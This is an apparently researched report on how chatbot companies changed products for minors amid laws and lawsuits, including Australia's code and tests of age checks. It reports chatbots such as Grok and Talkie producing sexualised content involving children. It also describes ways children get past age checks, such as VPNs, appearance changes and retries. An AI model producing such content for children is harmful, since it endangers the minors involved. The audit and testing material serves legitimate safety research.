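Character.AI's restrictions began with a lawsuit. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after a long romantic exchange with one of its chatbots, sued the company. That same day, Character.AI introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

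A year later, the company went much further. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would no longer be able to have open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit, and that it was building other activities for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Because talking to characters was the service's main attraction, this came close to withdrawing the product from teenagers.

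Character.AI said it had listened to regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted that the decision followed a growing number of civil lawsuits over the previous year. Both accounts can be true, and a company that families are suing has little reason to cite the lawsuits as its motive, since that might look like an admission.

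The ban applied everywhere, but the company phased in enforcement. Two days after the announcement, chief executive Karandeep Anand told users on Reddit that age checks would come country by country, starting with the United States and reaching the rest of the world over the next few months (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The system combined an in-house model with outside tools such as Persona, a contractor OpenAI also uses. Anand said the company was also working with Google to reuse age checks Google had already done on its account holders.

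An undated guide to Character.AI on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, gives 16 as the minimum age for an account and describes the coming ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. It also warns that users only enter a date of birth, which nobody verifies. A 16-year-old in Wales would therefore lose access to open-ended chat unless she had lied about her age.

Australian pressure may have led Character.AI to introduce age checks in Australia sooner, but the company had already planned to check ages worldwide. eSafety, the Australian regulator, reports that after its notices of October 2025, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s. The company announced the removal of chat 13 days after the notice, but applied it to teenagers in every country. 9to5Mac's *Australia may push Apple to block AI apps* reports that the regulator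 had said it might press app stores and search engines to block services that failed to verify ages, which gave Character.AI a reason to have its Australian checks ready by the March deadline.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 makes the ban's effect on the business harder to judge, because the company blamed legal and regulatory troubles in general. Those could include the loss of teenage users and the cost of the lawsuits and age checks.

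### Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI

Meta offers a general assistant and AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and its other apps. In August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters reported on its internal chatbot policies, the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to avoid romantic talk with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with characters. It planned to release them first in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension covered users who had given a teenage birth date and those its software flagged as likely teenagers. These users could still use the general assistant. According to The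 Next Web, Meta said in July that it would alert parents when teenagers discussed self-harm with its AI.

Meta planned the parental controls for four countries but applied the suspension worldwide. Character.AI likewise removed chat everywhere at once, then built its age checks one country at a time. Removing a feature takes no translation and little testing, so a company can do it quickly in every country. Blunt restrictions may therefore spread more easily than carefully designed safeguards, whether or not they protect children better.

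In 2025 Google began letting children under 13 use its chatbot, Gemini, through accounts that a parent manages. The minimum age for an unsupervised Google account varies by country: 13 in most places, 14 in Italy and 16 in Germany. These differences match the ages of digital consent that EU countries have set under the GDPR. They are a clear example of a company adapting to local law, and they predate the laws on chatbots.

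Anthropic restricts its chatbot, Claude, to adults in every country. In December 2025 it said that users had to confirm at sign-up that they were at least 18, and that it closed accounts it found to belong to minors. Its software flagged conversations in which a user mentioned being younger. Anthropic adopted this policy before legislators turned to children's chatbots, so their laws can't have caused it. An adults-only policy doesn't end a company's duties, though. Under New York's new law, a company can't rely on a user's own word that they are an adult, so confirmation at sign-up would not allow it to offer New Yorkers the features that the law bars for minors.

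The clearest geographic split concerns images. In early January 2026, users of X were using xAI's Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users worldwide. It also said it would geo-block the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal, which left X to determine where the block applied.

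### Why the behaviour travels and the age check doesn't

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta all changed what teenagers can do worldwide, but OpenAI and Character.AI identify teenagers differently from country to country. The cost formulas in the second section explain much of this for OpenAI, since a teen mode puts only the revenue from teenagers at risk. OpenAI says, as Mitchell reported, that nearly 90% of the teenagers who use ChatGPT in a given week use it for learning, finding information, building skills or productivity. Most of them therefore lose little when it refuses romantic role play. OpenAI gives up some advertising revenue because it doesn't show advertisements in accounts it believes belong to under-18s, but it would lose much more if it treated millions of adults as teenagers.

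A compulsory age check affects adults too, and companies have to adapt it to each country. The identity documents that Persona accepts differ by country, as does whether it asks for a selfie, a document or both. Privacy law also differs, which probably explains why age prediction was delayed in Europe. By contrast, a company can write an instruction such as "don't claim to have feelings" once and give it to a model that serves every country.

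So a company can truthfully describe a policy as worldwide even though the protection it gives children varies from place to place. The size of the difference depends on how many children give a false age and how many of them the software catches. OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its age prediction. A later section covers tests of such systems.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers everywhere fits the formulas badly. They predict that a large company will apply an expensive restriction only where the law requires it, and that a small company may leave those places. Ending open-ended chat was about as expensive as a restriction on teenagers could be. Neither New York's first companion law nor California's SB 243 required it, so the explanation must be something the formulas leave out.

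### What else was happening

The next table sets the companies' changes beside the events that might have caused them.

| Date | Laws and regulators | Lawsuits, press and politics | Company changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | The Setzer family sues Character.AI | Character.AI limits sexual chat with minors |
| August 2025 | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies about children | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot policies; parents sue OpenAI over their son's suicide | Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers |
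| September 2025 | Australia registers its codes (9th); the US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry (11th); Brazil enacts its statute (17th) | Senate hearing on harm from chatbots (16th) | OpenAI announces its plan for age prediction (16th), then releases parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 (13th); eSafety sends its notices (16th) | Senators introduce the GUARD Act (28th) | Character.AI announces its ban (29th) |
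| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1st) | Scandal over Grok's images; Meta prepares for a child-safety trial in New Mexico | xAI limits images (14th); OpenAI releases age prediction (20th); Meta suspends AI characters for teenagers (23rd) |
| March 2026 | Australia's codes and Brazil's statute take effect | | Character.AI introduces age checks in Australia around this time |
| July and August 2026 | The EU designates ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (31 August) | News of the EU's plan (30 July) | Meta announces alerts for parents; OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18 August) |
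| September and October 2026 | California enacts SB 1119; New York enacts S9051B | | |

The dates alone are weak evidence of what led OpenAI to announce age prediction in September 2025. Within nine days that month, Australia registered its codes, the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, the US Senate held its hearing, OpenAI made its announcement and Brazil enacted its statute. Brazil's president signed the statute the day after the announcement, so the signing could not have prompted the plan, but Brazil's Congress had passed the bill in August and OpenAI could have expected it to become law.

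The cause of Character.AI's October ban is harder to identify. The company announced it 16 days after California's governor signed SB 243, 13 days after eSafety's notice and one day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. A company can't build an age-checking model in a day, and probably not in 13, so the work must have started earlier. That suggests the ban was a response to older pressures, such as the lawsuits and perhaps the federal inquiry in September. But the company may have been preparing the ban for months and then timed the announcement in response to one of the October events.

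Fraser and colleagues note that Australia, New York and California introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, while OpenAI and Character.AI were tightening their own policies amid lawsuits. The same few deaths drove legislators, lawyers and product teams, so a change that came soon after a law could have come just as soon without it.

### The case for legislation

The best argument that laws caused the worldwide changes is that companies prepare for laws before they take effect. OpenAI released age prediction when California's SB 243 was already in force, seven weeks before Australia's codes began to apply to chatbots and eight weeks before Brazil's statute took effect. None of these laws required exactly this system, but each gave OpenAI a reason to know which of its users were children. As the calculation in the second section showed, several different laws can make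 one worldwide product cheaper than many local ones. OpenAI's document for Brazil is consistent with this explanation, because it presents age prediction as part of how the company protects minors under the statute.

On 30 July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* that Brussels planned to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act as soon as August. OpenAI launched its teen version less than three weeks later, and the designation followed on 31 August. The teen version should help OpenAI when it has to explain how it reduces risks to minors. But the company had been working towards a separate version for teenagers since September 2025, and the Act does not bar chatbots from calling themselves friends, so the designation probably affected the timing of the launch at most.

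The relationship rules resemble New York's law more closely. Both stop a chatbot from suggesting to a teenager that it is a friend or has feelings. OpenAI launched its version ten weeks before the governor signed the law, so it may have been preparing for the bill, whose text was already public. If so, it prepared for only part of it. New York also bars flattery and opinions, and restricts the use of what a child said more than twelve hours earlier. OpenAI has announced no similar limits for teenagers, and it lets parents turn memory off, which implies that memory is on by default. California will require it to be off by default from July 2027. A company designing its product to meet these two laws would have made different choices.

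Companies can also influence the law. In its blueprint, OpenAI urged European lawmakers to require age prediction, a protective default when a user's age is in doubt, alerts to linked parents about suicidal intent, and safeguards against chatbots that pose as conscious, as friends or as romantic partners. ChatGPT already did most of this or would by August. David Vogel described this kind of lobbying, in which a company argues for a standard it already meets. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to keep a clear legal distinction between AI tools and other digital services, which would help keep ChatGPT out of restrictions meant for social media. If the EU adopts these proposals, people may later credit the law for features that ChatGPT already had.

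### The case for lawsuits and reputation

Character.AI announced new safety measures in October 2024, on the same day the Setzer family sued it. This is the closest link in the record between pressure on a company and a change to its product. No new law on chatbots and children was about to take effect anywhere. The company had presumably at least begun preparing the measures earlier, since it could hardly have written and tested them in a day, but it is hard to think of another reason for announcing them that day.

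The link between legal pressure and product changes is similar but looser in OpenAI's case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued the company in late August 2025, and three weeks later it announced its plan, on the day of the Senate hearing. By the end of the year it faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to Panzer. Its exposure was large. OpenAI estimates, in a figure cited by Fraser and colleagues, that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that involve suicidal thoughts or intent, which is more than a million people a week out of around 800 million. European law put much less pressure on the companies at the time, and Figueiredo and Brandstätter wrote that September that the companies were showing what self-regulation might look like.

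Lawsuits also explain why the changes were uniform, which the cost of compliance can't explain in Character.AI's case. A company would find it hard to justify to an American jury why it gave a safeguard only to children in places with strict laws.

Revenue is a third possible cause. OpenAI wrote in January that age prediction would also let it "treat adults like adults". A month earlier, its chief executive of applications, Fidji Simo, had said she expected an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). A company that wants to offer sexual material to adults needs a way to keep children from seeing it, whether or not the law requires one. Il Sole 24 Ore described separating users by age as a way both to protect minors and to make the service more engaging for adults.

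### Which changes can be attributed

Differences between places are the best evidence of a law's effect. When a company behaves differently in one place and cites that place's law, the law is almost certainly the reason. The Italian age check and xAI's geo-block are both examples. Google's minimum ages also count, because they closely match national consent ages. The delay to age prediction in the EU is a slightly weaker case, since OpenAI referred only to regional requirements. Even in these cases, the law may explain only where a company made a change. For example, xAI acted in January 2026 because of the scandal over Grok's pictures, and applied the geo-block where it did because of local laws.

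The worldwide changes can't be attributed in the same way, because there is no unaffected country to compare. The evidence points to lawsuits as the cause of Character.AI's first restrictions and, less strongly, of its ban. Meta suspended AI characters days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin, so the trial may have influenced the decision, but Meta's stated reason, that a better version was on the way, is also plausible. Laws, lawsuits, bad publicity and the wish to sell more to adults all pushed OpenAI towards age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered. Internal emails might show this if one of the lawsuits makes them public.

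The contrast between laws and lawsuits is a little misleading, because the families are also relying on American law, mostly old rules about negligence and defective products. If fear of American juries led Character.AI to close its characters to teenagers in the UK and Australia, then one country's law changed a product worldwide without a statute on chatbots. Research on the Brussels effect focuses on regulators and market size, and largely overlooks this influence of lawsuits.

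## How fifty chatbots responded to Australia's code

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are the clearest case so far of one mid-sized market imposing a chatbot rule on mostly foreign companies. The duty to check ages or filter restricted content began on 9 March 2026 for every chatbot provider. It covers many companion apps that have probably faced less risk from American lawsuits than OpenAI or Character.AI, so if one of those apps changed what it offered Australians in early 2026, the codes are a likely reason.

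### The count a week before the deadline

The only broad count of how chatbots responded to the code comes from Reuters, which reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products and published the results on 2 March in *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). Reuters used each chatbot's replies to requests for restricted content and for its moderation policy, published terms of service and other statements, and what the companies told it.

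| What Reuters found | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance in place or announced | 9 | 18% |
| A filter for all users, or a plan to block Australia | 11 | 22% |
| No apparent steps | 30 | 60% |

Companion chatbots did worse than the group as a whole. Three-quarters had neither a filter nor an age check, working or planned, and one in six lacked the published email address for reporting breaches that the code also requires.

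Most of the large general assistants had begun to introduce age checks or filters, including ChatGPT and Claude, according to Reuters. Grok, the main exception, had no age check or text filter, and its maker, xAI, didn't answer Reuters' questions.

Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* cited the same review under a heading that called AI companies "mostly" compliant, while Reuters itself found that only a minority of products complied. Both descriptions are defensible, because Reuters counted every product equally but children use some more than others. In eSafety's survey, 5% of children had ever used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and fewer than 1% had used Chub AI or Nomi. The 30 products with no apparent safeguards may therefore account for a small part of children's chatbot use, though possibly a large part of their sexual conversations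 with chatbots.

The second row of the table combines two very different responses. Companies that filter restricted content for all users may be applying the same policy worldwide, while companies that block Australia are leaving the market. Reuters doesn't say how many of the 11 chose each, and it names only HammerAI, a companion app, as planning a block.

The count of 30 may also be too high. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters they would comply but didn't say how, and it isn't clear which row they are in. Even if all four belong in the bottom row and did comply, 26 products would remain, still more than half. Some companies may not have known about the rule. Jennifer Duxbury, who led the drafting of the AI code for the industry group DIGI, said that eSafety was still trying to notify chatbot services and that any company operating in Australia was responsible for knowing the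 law.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a company that waited until the last weekend to change its product would have looked as if it were doing nothing on 2 March. Chai did something close to this, telling eSafety that "as of March 8th", the day before the deadline, it was no longer offering free access in Australia.

### What four companion apps told the regulator

eSafety's notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi provide more detail about fewer products. They asked each company about its practices from 1 July to 30 September 2025, before the chatbot duties began, so the answers serve as a baseline. The questions covered age checks, enforcement of the terms of service, staffing, the AI models in use, training data, safety testing, and the handling of users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

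The notices came under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, government standards that companies don't have to meet but must report on when asked. A company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety.

The four were among the companion apps most popular with Australian children, but they weren't a random sample. According to an internal briefing in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), the regulator usually limits such a round to four companies because a larger number delays the review. The regulator also considers how many Australians use a service and how much the company has already published about safety. ChatGPT and Grok didn't receive notices.

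The next table shows the main differences between the four. Its percentages are shares of all the AI models each company used, including some that never write to users.

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action against users found to be under the minimum age | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Models with no check for sexual content in users' messages | None | 22% | 50% | All |
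| Referral to help when a user's message mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff working on trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |

The percentages look more precise than they are. All of Nomi's figures would fit a total of six models, so 50% probably means three. eSafety also contradicts itself about how many of Nomi's models had no check for self-harm material in their output. It reports 17% in one place and 83% in another, which would mean one model and five models respectively if the total is six.

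The finding on Chai's crisis referrals is also uncertain. eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to support, but its report includes Chai's statement that a special model handled messages about self-harm and offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety ran no technical tests, so its report cannot establish whether Chai directed users to support.

The presence of a filter also doesn't show that it worked. eSafety asked for the error rate of every tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi had stopped recording the rates for some tools and didn't know them for others. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, while Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways.

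User complaints are also a poor measure of safety. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography worldwide in the quarter, while Chai confirmed 504 and Nomi confirmed none. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography, so users had little basis for reporting it as a breach.

Character.AI had by far the most safeguards. Its version for under-18s ran on a model with extra guardrails, filtered more content, offered fewer characters and notified users after an hour. But these protections applied only to children who had given their real age. The company ended open-ended chat in this version soon afterwards.

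### Leaving, charging and promising

Chub AI left Australia before it could be fined under the code. According to eSafety, it withdrew on 1 October 2025, during discussions with the regulator. This was 15 days before eSafety sent the formal notice and more than five months before the chatbot duties began. eSafety still sent the notice because it had no assurance that the company wouldn't return.

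Chub AI had first tried a local response, telling eSafety that it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. Australians who searched for some of these characters saw a message that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so it could get them round the block.

Chai began requiring Australians to pay for a subscription before they can chat, though they can still download the app. This probably keeps out many younger children, who have no way to pay, but it isn't an age check. A 16-year-old with a bank card could subscribe, while an adult who doesn't want to pay loses access. eSafety nevertheless called the four companies' changes positive developments, but did not say whether a paywall would satisfy the code.

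Nomi promised to introduce further age assurance. It also made a small change, adding a hidden, permanent instruction for its companions to refuse child sexual abuse material and not to encourage self-harm. Nomi said this applies to every companion and mentioned no limit by country, so the change appears to be uniform across countries. It also appears to have cost the company very little.

HammerAI told Reuters that it would block Australia "initially" in order to comply, which suggests that it hoped to return.

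Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, doesn't make chatbots, but the same set of codes covers it. Biometric Update reported that Aylo had blocked Australians from its sites entirely, but the article also quotes a more specific account from eSafety, that Aylo would offer only "safe for work" material on its free services there instead of checking ages. Aylo had helped to draft the codes. It had already blocked users in France, Britain and more than 20 American states.

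Talkie, the companion app that MiniMax runs outside China, was still open to Australians more than eight months after the deadline. In November 2026, Apple removed it from its App Store worldwide after journalists from Australia's ABC and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked Apple for comment. Parents in Australia and the United States had told the journalists about sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) reported that the app had about 11 million monthly users and was rated 18+, but had faced criticism for weak age checks.

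Days later, Talkie blocked access to its website in Australia and Britain, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). Reports of the web block mention no other countries, although American parents had also complained. Apple applied its own policy on sexual content everywhere, while Talkie seems to have restricted its website only in the two countries where the journalists worked, both of which have online safety regulators.

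### Did size predict the response?

The cost formulas in the second section predict that an expensive rule will drive small companies out, while large ones will stay and apply it locally. Chub AI fits the prediction for small companies, and HammerAI apparently does too. Nomi stayed, though it had only seven employees. Chai, also small, responded locally with a paywall in Australia. Under the formulas, a local response is too expensive for a small company because it requires a separate version, but a paywall for one country is hardly a separate version, and it brings in money.

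Reuters counted both ChatGPT and Claude as compliant, but neither is evidence that Australia's code changed anything. OpenAI had already introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in most countries in January, so by March it had little left to build for Australia. Claude was already restricted to adults.

Aylo is a large company that behaved more like a small one. This makes sense if companies respond mainly to the share of users a rule drives away. A visitor who meets an age check on a free pornography site can open another site within seconds. If nearly all visitors did so, Aylo would lose almost as many users by checking ages in Australia as by withdrawing its free pornography there, and it would also have to pay for the checks. The same could be true of a companion app that mainly sells sexual chat, whatever its size.

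The formulas compare three responses but omit the most common one in Reuters' count, which was doing nothing visible. For a small company, that may well have been the cheapest response. The large penalty applies to a company that disobeys a direction to comply, and in one case eSafety gave the company 14 days to obey. A small foreign company can therefore keep operating in Australia without complying until it receives a direction, then leave. In the invented example, leaving Australia cost the small company 3% of its revenue. By waiting, it keeps that revenue until the regulator acts against it, which may never happen.

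Some providers of "nudify" services seem to have behaved this way. eSafety records that an Argentina-based provider ignored its first approach, and the regulator then issued a formal direction.

App stores could make it much riskier for companies to wait before complying. A small company that leaves Australia loses only its Australian revenue, but one that Apple removes worldwide may lose a large part of its business. In February, Apple also announced tighter age checks for downloading 18+ apps in Australia. eSafety notes that app stores had until 9 September to assess their risks under their own code. Even if a companion app's maker did nothing, the app might therefore have become harder for Australian children to download, though they could still open its website.

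### Counts since March

Nobody appears to have repeated Reuters' chatbot count. The nearest later figures are for nudify services, which the same codes cover. In mid-2026, eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reported that the seven most widely used had withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Three had just gone offline in Australia, and three others had left earlier and returned under new owners with age checks. The seventh had only promised to comply within three weeks. By October the total was eight, according to AAP's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

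The result for nudify services, seven out of seven, is far better than the 20 out of 50 for chatbots, but the two aren't directly comparable. eSafety had pursued the nudify services individually, whereas most of the chatbots Reuters counted had only received a deadline. Nudify services are also easier to pursue because they have one obvious purpose and few defenders. Still, the contrast suggests that many chatbot companies would comply or leave if eSafety wrote to each of them.

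### What happened to the children

Neither Reuters nor eSafety measured what children experienced after the code began. Counts of company actions can differ widely from counts of children affected, as Australia's minimum age for social media accounts shows. Platforms reported removing, deactivating or restricting about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Yet early research cited in eSafety's briefing found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 49.7% to 31.3%. Some of the children who still had accounts had kept their old ones, and others had opened new ones. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children evade social media age checks, notes that little research has examined how young people encounter these systems.

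For chatbots, the regulator could repeat its survey to measure change. In early 2026, 4% of the 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a chatbot told eSafety that one had chatted with them about kissing or sex. If each survey included roughly 1,000 teenage users, a fall to 2% would probably be too large to be chance, but a fall to 3% could be chance. Children may be reluctant to admit to such conversations, but this matters less for the comparison if they are equally reluctant in both surveys.

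### An audit that would settle more

A survey can't show whether a company changed its product abroad. To find out, researchers would need to send identical prompts from matched accounts in several countries and compare the replies. The figures below are invented and give the share of requests for sexual role play that a chatbot refuses. Toronto represents places without the Australian rule.

| Invented chatbot | Child in Sydney | Child in Toronto | Adult in Sydney | Adult in Toronto | What the company did |
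|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% | Protected children everywhere |
| B | 95% | 30% | 20% | 20% | Protected children only in Australia |
| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Filtered for everyone everywhere |
| D | 95% | 30% | 95% | 20% | Filtered for everyone in Australia |

Reuters' method would put C and D in the same row, although only C applies the restriction abroad. A third kind of account, in which a supposed child has entered an adult's birth date, would show whether the age check catches children who lie. The prompts should also cover self-harm and relationships, for instance by asking whether the chatbot is the user's friend. They should include harmless questions too, to show whether a chatbot refuses too much.

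Chatbots give varying answers to the same prompt, so the researchers would need many attempts. With 100 prompts per account, they could just about distinguish a refusal rate of 90% in one city from 80% in another. Covering 50 products with three kinds of account in four countries would take 60,000 conversations, which software could run. Companies change their models often, so all the accounts for a product should be tested on the same days. The people grading the replies should not know which account produced them.

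One round would show where the products differ but not why. To link a change to a law, researchers would need rounds before and after the law takes effect. It is too late for that in Australia, but New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 and most of California's new duties start on 1 July, so a first round this December could serve as a baseline for both.

No published study seems to have compared how chatbots behave under different countries' child safety laws. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) comes closest, but it evaluates age checks on adult websites in Europe. One obstacle is that the testing itself could be illegal. Australia's definition of child sexual abuse material includes text and AI-generated material, so a researcher who poses as a 14-year-old and gets a chatbot to write a sexual scene may have created something unlawful. Researchers would have to stop at the first sign that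 the chatbot was complying, or work under a regulator's authority. eSafety is probably in the best position to run the Australian part, because it already uses user-testing to check social media platforms and has the power to investigate chatbot companies under the codes.

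## Tests of age checks and location checks

A company that protects children only in Australia has to identify which of its users are children and which are in Australia. If it gets either wrong for a child, that child gets the ordinary product. Giving everyone the protected version requires neither check, so the accuracy of the checks affects whether it is worth trying to limit the protections to one country.

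### How the checks work

In a document check, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software reads the date of birth. The user then usually takes a selfie for the software to compare with the photo on the document, often with a liveness test to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Lueks and colleagues, who assessed the main methods in March 2026, also describe a variant in which the user logs in to a bank, phone company or government service that already knows their age and passes the answer on. They rate both versions as highly reliable because the information comes from official records.

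Age checks intrude heavily on privacy. The chatbot company needs to know only whether a user is old enough, but the company doing the check also sees the user's name, full date of birth and face. *X-rated Compliance Theater* mentions a 2025 breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that exposed images of government identity documents. If a bank confirms the user's age instead, it may learn which websites its customers visit.

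Digital credentials could avoid much of the privacy loss from age checks. The user proves their age once, and an app on their phone stores a signed credential. When a website requests proof of age, the app sends a cryptographic proof that the user is over 18. In the best designs, the proof reveals nothing else, the issuer can't see where the user presents the credential, and websites can't use it to recognise a returning visitor. Simpler designs that issue a batch of single-use tokens are less private, because the issuer may be able to trace the tokens. With all of these designs, an adult can complete the check once on a child's phone, and the child will then pass every time.

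Face estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people of known ages to estimate a person's age from a selfie, without an identity document. Companies that sell the technology call it privacy-friendly because it doesn't require a name. Lueks and colleagues disagree, because face data is sensitive and outsiders usually can't verify that the company has deleted it.

Inference from behaviour, the method behind ChatGPT's age prediction, requires no action from the user. It can also run continuously, so it may detect when a child takes over an adult's account. But it works poorly on new accounts and gives companies a reason to collect and keep more data. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only 16% of adults were comfortable with a company tracking their activity to guess their age, compared with about 38% for a face or voice scan and two-thirds for showing an identity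 card.

### Face estimates near the age limit

Companies often advertise their software's average error, but the errors that matter legally are those that put someone on the wrong side of an age limit. Lueks and colleagues report that in 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST, even the best face algorithms were wrong by an average of three to five years for teenagers. Every algorithm placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

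If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years (an average error of about 3.2 years), the software would estimate a 17-year-old's age as 18 or older about 40% of the time. The usual remedy is a "challenge age", as in shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. With a challenge age of 25, only about 2% of 17-year-olds would pass on the face scan alone. But about 77% of 22-year-olds would need a second check, so much of the extra accuracy comes from asking young adults for documents.

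*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) gives a real example of the gap between average error and wrongful rejections, at a much higher age threshold of 60. Its model had an average error of 2.94 years but wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people. Allowing a margin around the threshold reduced this to 11.0%.

Users can also change how they look. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) tested whether models could recognise children under 13. The most damaging of several simple changes in appearance reduced a model's accuracy from 84.9% to 53.3% in one set of results and from 98.7% to 88.7% in another. The size of the drop evidently depends considerably on whose faces are tested.

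Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services in Britain, mostly pornography sites, social media and dating apps, which completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. They offered face estimation more often than any other method. Of the five social media services that put only their adult material behind a check, four used face estimation without a challenge age, which is a threshold set above the minimum age to allow for errors in the estimate.

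In December 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new child-safety duties took effect. The panel included only 118 teenagers in December, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall, but the result rules out anything close to full exclusion of this age group. The apps have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness tests.

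It is harder to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old than from a 30-year-old, and fewer records help. *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 Ofcom set out which checks it considers good enough for Britain's planned ban on under-16s using social media. VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) lists them as photo identification, digital identity services, banking information and face estimation. To check whether someone is 18, Ofcom accepts these four methods and three others, which use credit cards, mobile contracts and email addresses. Those three are presumably little help in showing whether a teenager has turned 16. Photo identification is the fallback for the other accepted under-16 checks, but about 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

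An age check can fail even when it relies on a good document. Lueks and colleagues base their high rating on the quality of official records, whereas *X-rated Compliance Theater* tested the systems that adult websites in four European countries run. It found most methods largely ineffective, including documents combined with selfies. However, its tests assumed a user determined to get through, and many children are not that determined.

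### Guessing age from a voice

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could recognise from speech that a speaker was a child. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and 250 more in grades 3 to 5, roughly ages 8 to 11. They asked each model three times whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

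Every speaker was under 13, so every "yes" was an error. The table shows the share of valid answers that classified a child as over 13.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | No result | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | No result | 39.5% |
| Ages 8–11, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
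| Ages 8–11, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

The models got some information about age from the audio, since their estimates generally rose with the children's real ages. But on the scripted clips, Gemini's average error was 1.5 years, larger than the 1.1 years that answering "seven" every time would have produced.

Age estimates were less accurate from transcripts than from audio. Using transcripts alone, Gemini and GPT-4o each classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. This suggests that it will be hard for a system to recognise a child from a first short conversation. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's age prediction fails, because a chatbot company usually has months of messages to use rather than half a minute of speech.

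The three failures in the title would have escaped ordinary monitoring:

- An outdated piece of software garbled the recordings on their way to Gemini. The model still answered confidently, and put children with an average age of 7.4 at 36.8.
- OpenAI replaced one model with another during the study. The new model refused all 924 requests to say whether a speaker was over 13, so a company that had tested its age check on the old model would have had no working check.
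- Models contradicted themselves. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model said that a speaker was over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron said "over 13" for 39.5% of one set of clips, but estimated an age above 13 for only 8.9% of them.

An error rate for an age check means little unless the company also says how it counts refusals, because the product still has to treat the user as a child or an adult when the model refuses to answer. On the six-second clips, GPT-4o got 42.5% of the answers it gave wrong. With refusals included, the error rate would be 14.7% if the product treated users as children after a refusal, and 80.1% if it treated them as adults.

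Children are also more likely to pass if they can retry. In recordings with background noise, Gemini judged a child to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers, but 67.9% of the children passed at least once in 27 attempts each. Requiring two consistent answers cut the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings, though some children could still get through by trying again. The study had no adult speakers, so it couldn't measure how many adults these checks would have turned away.

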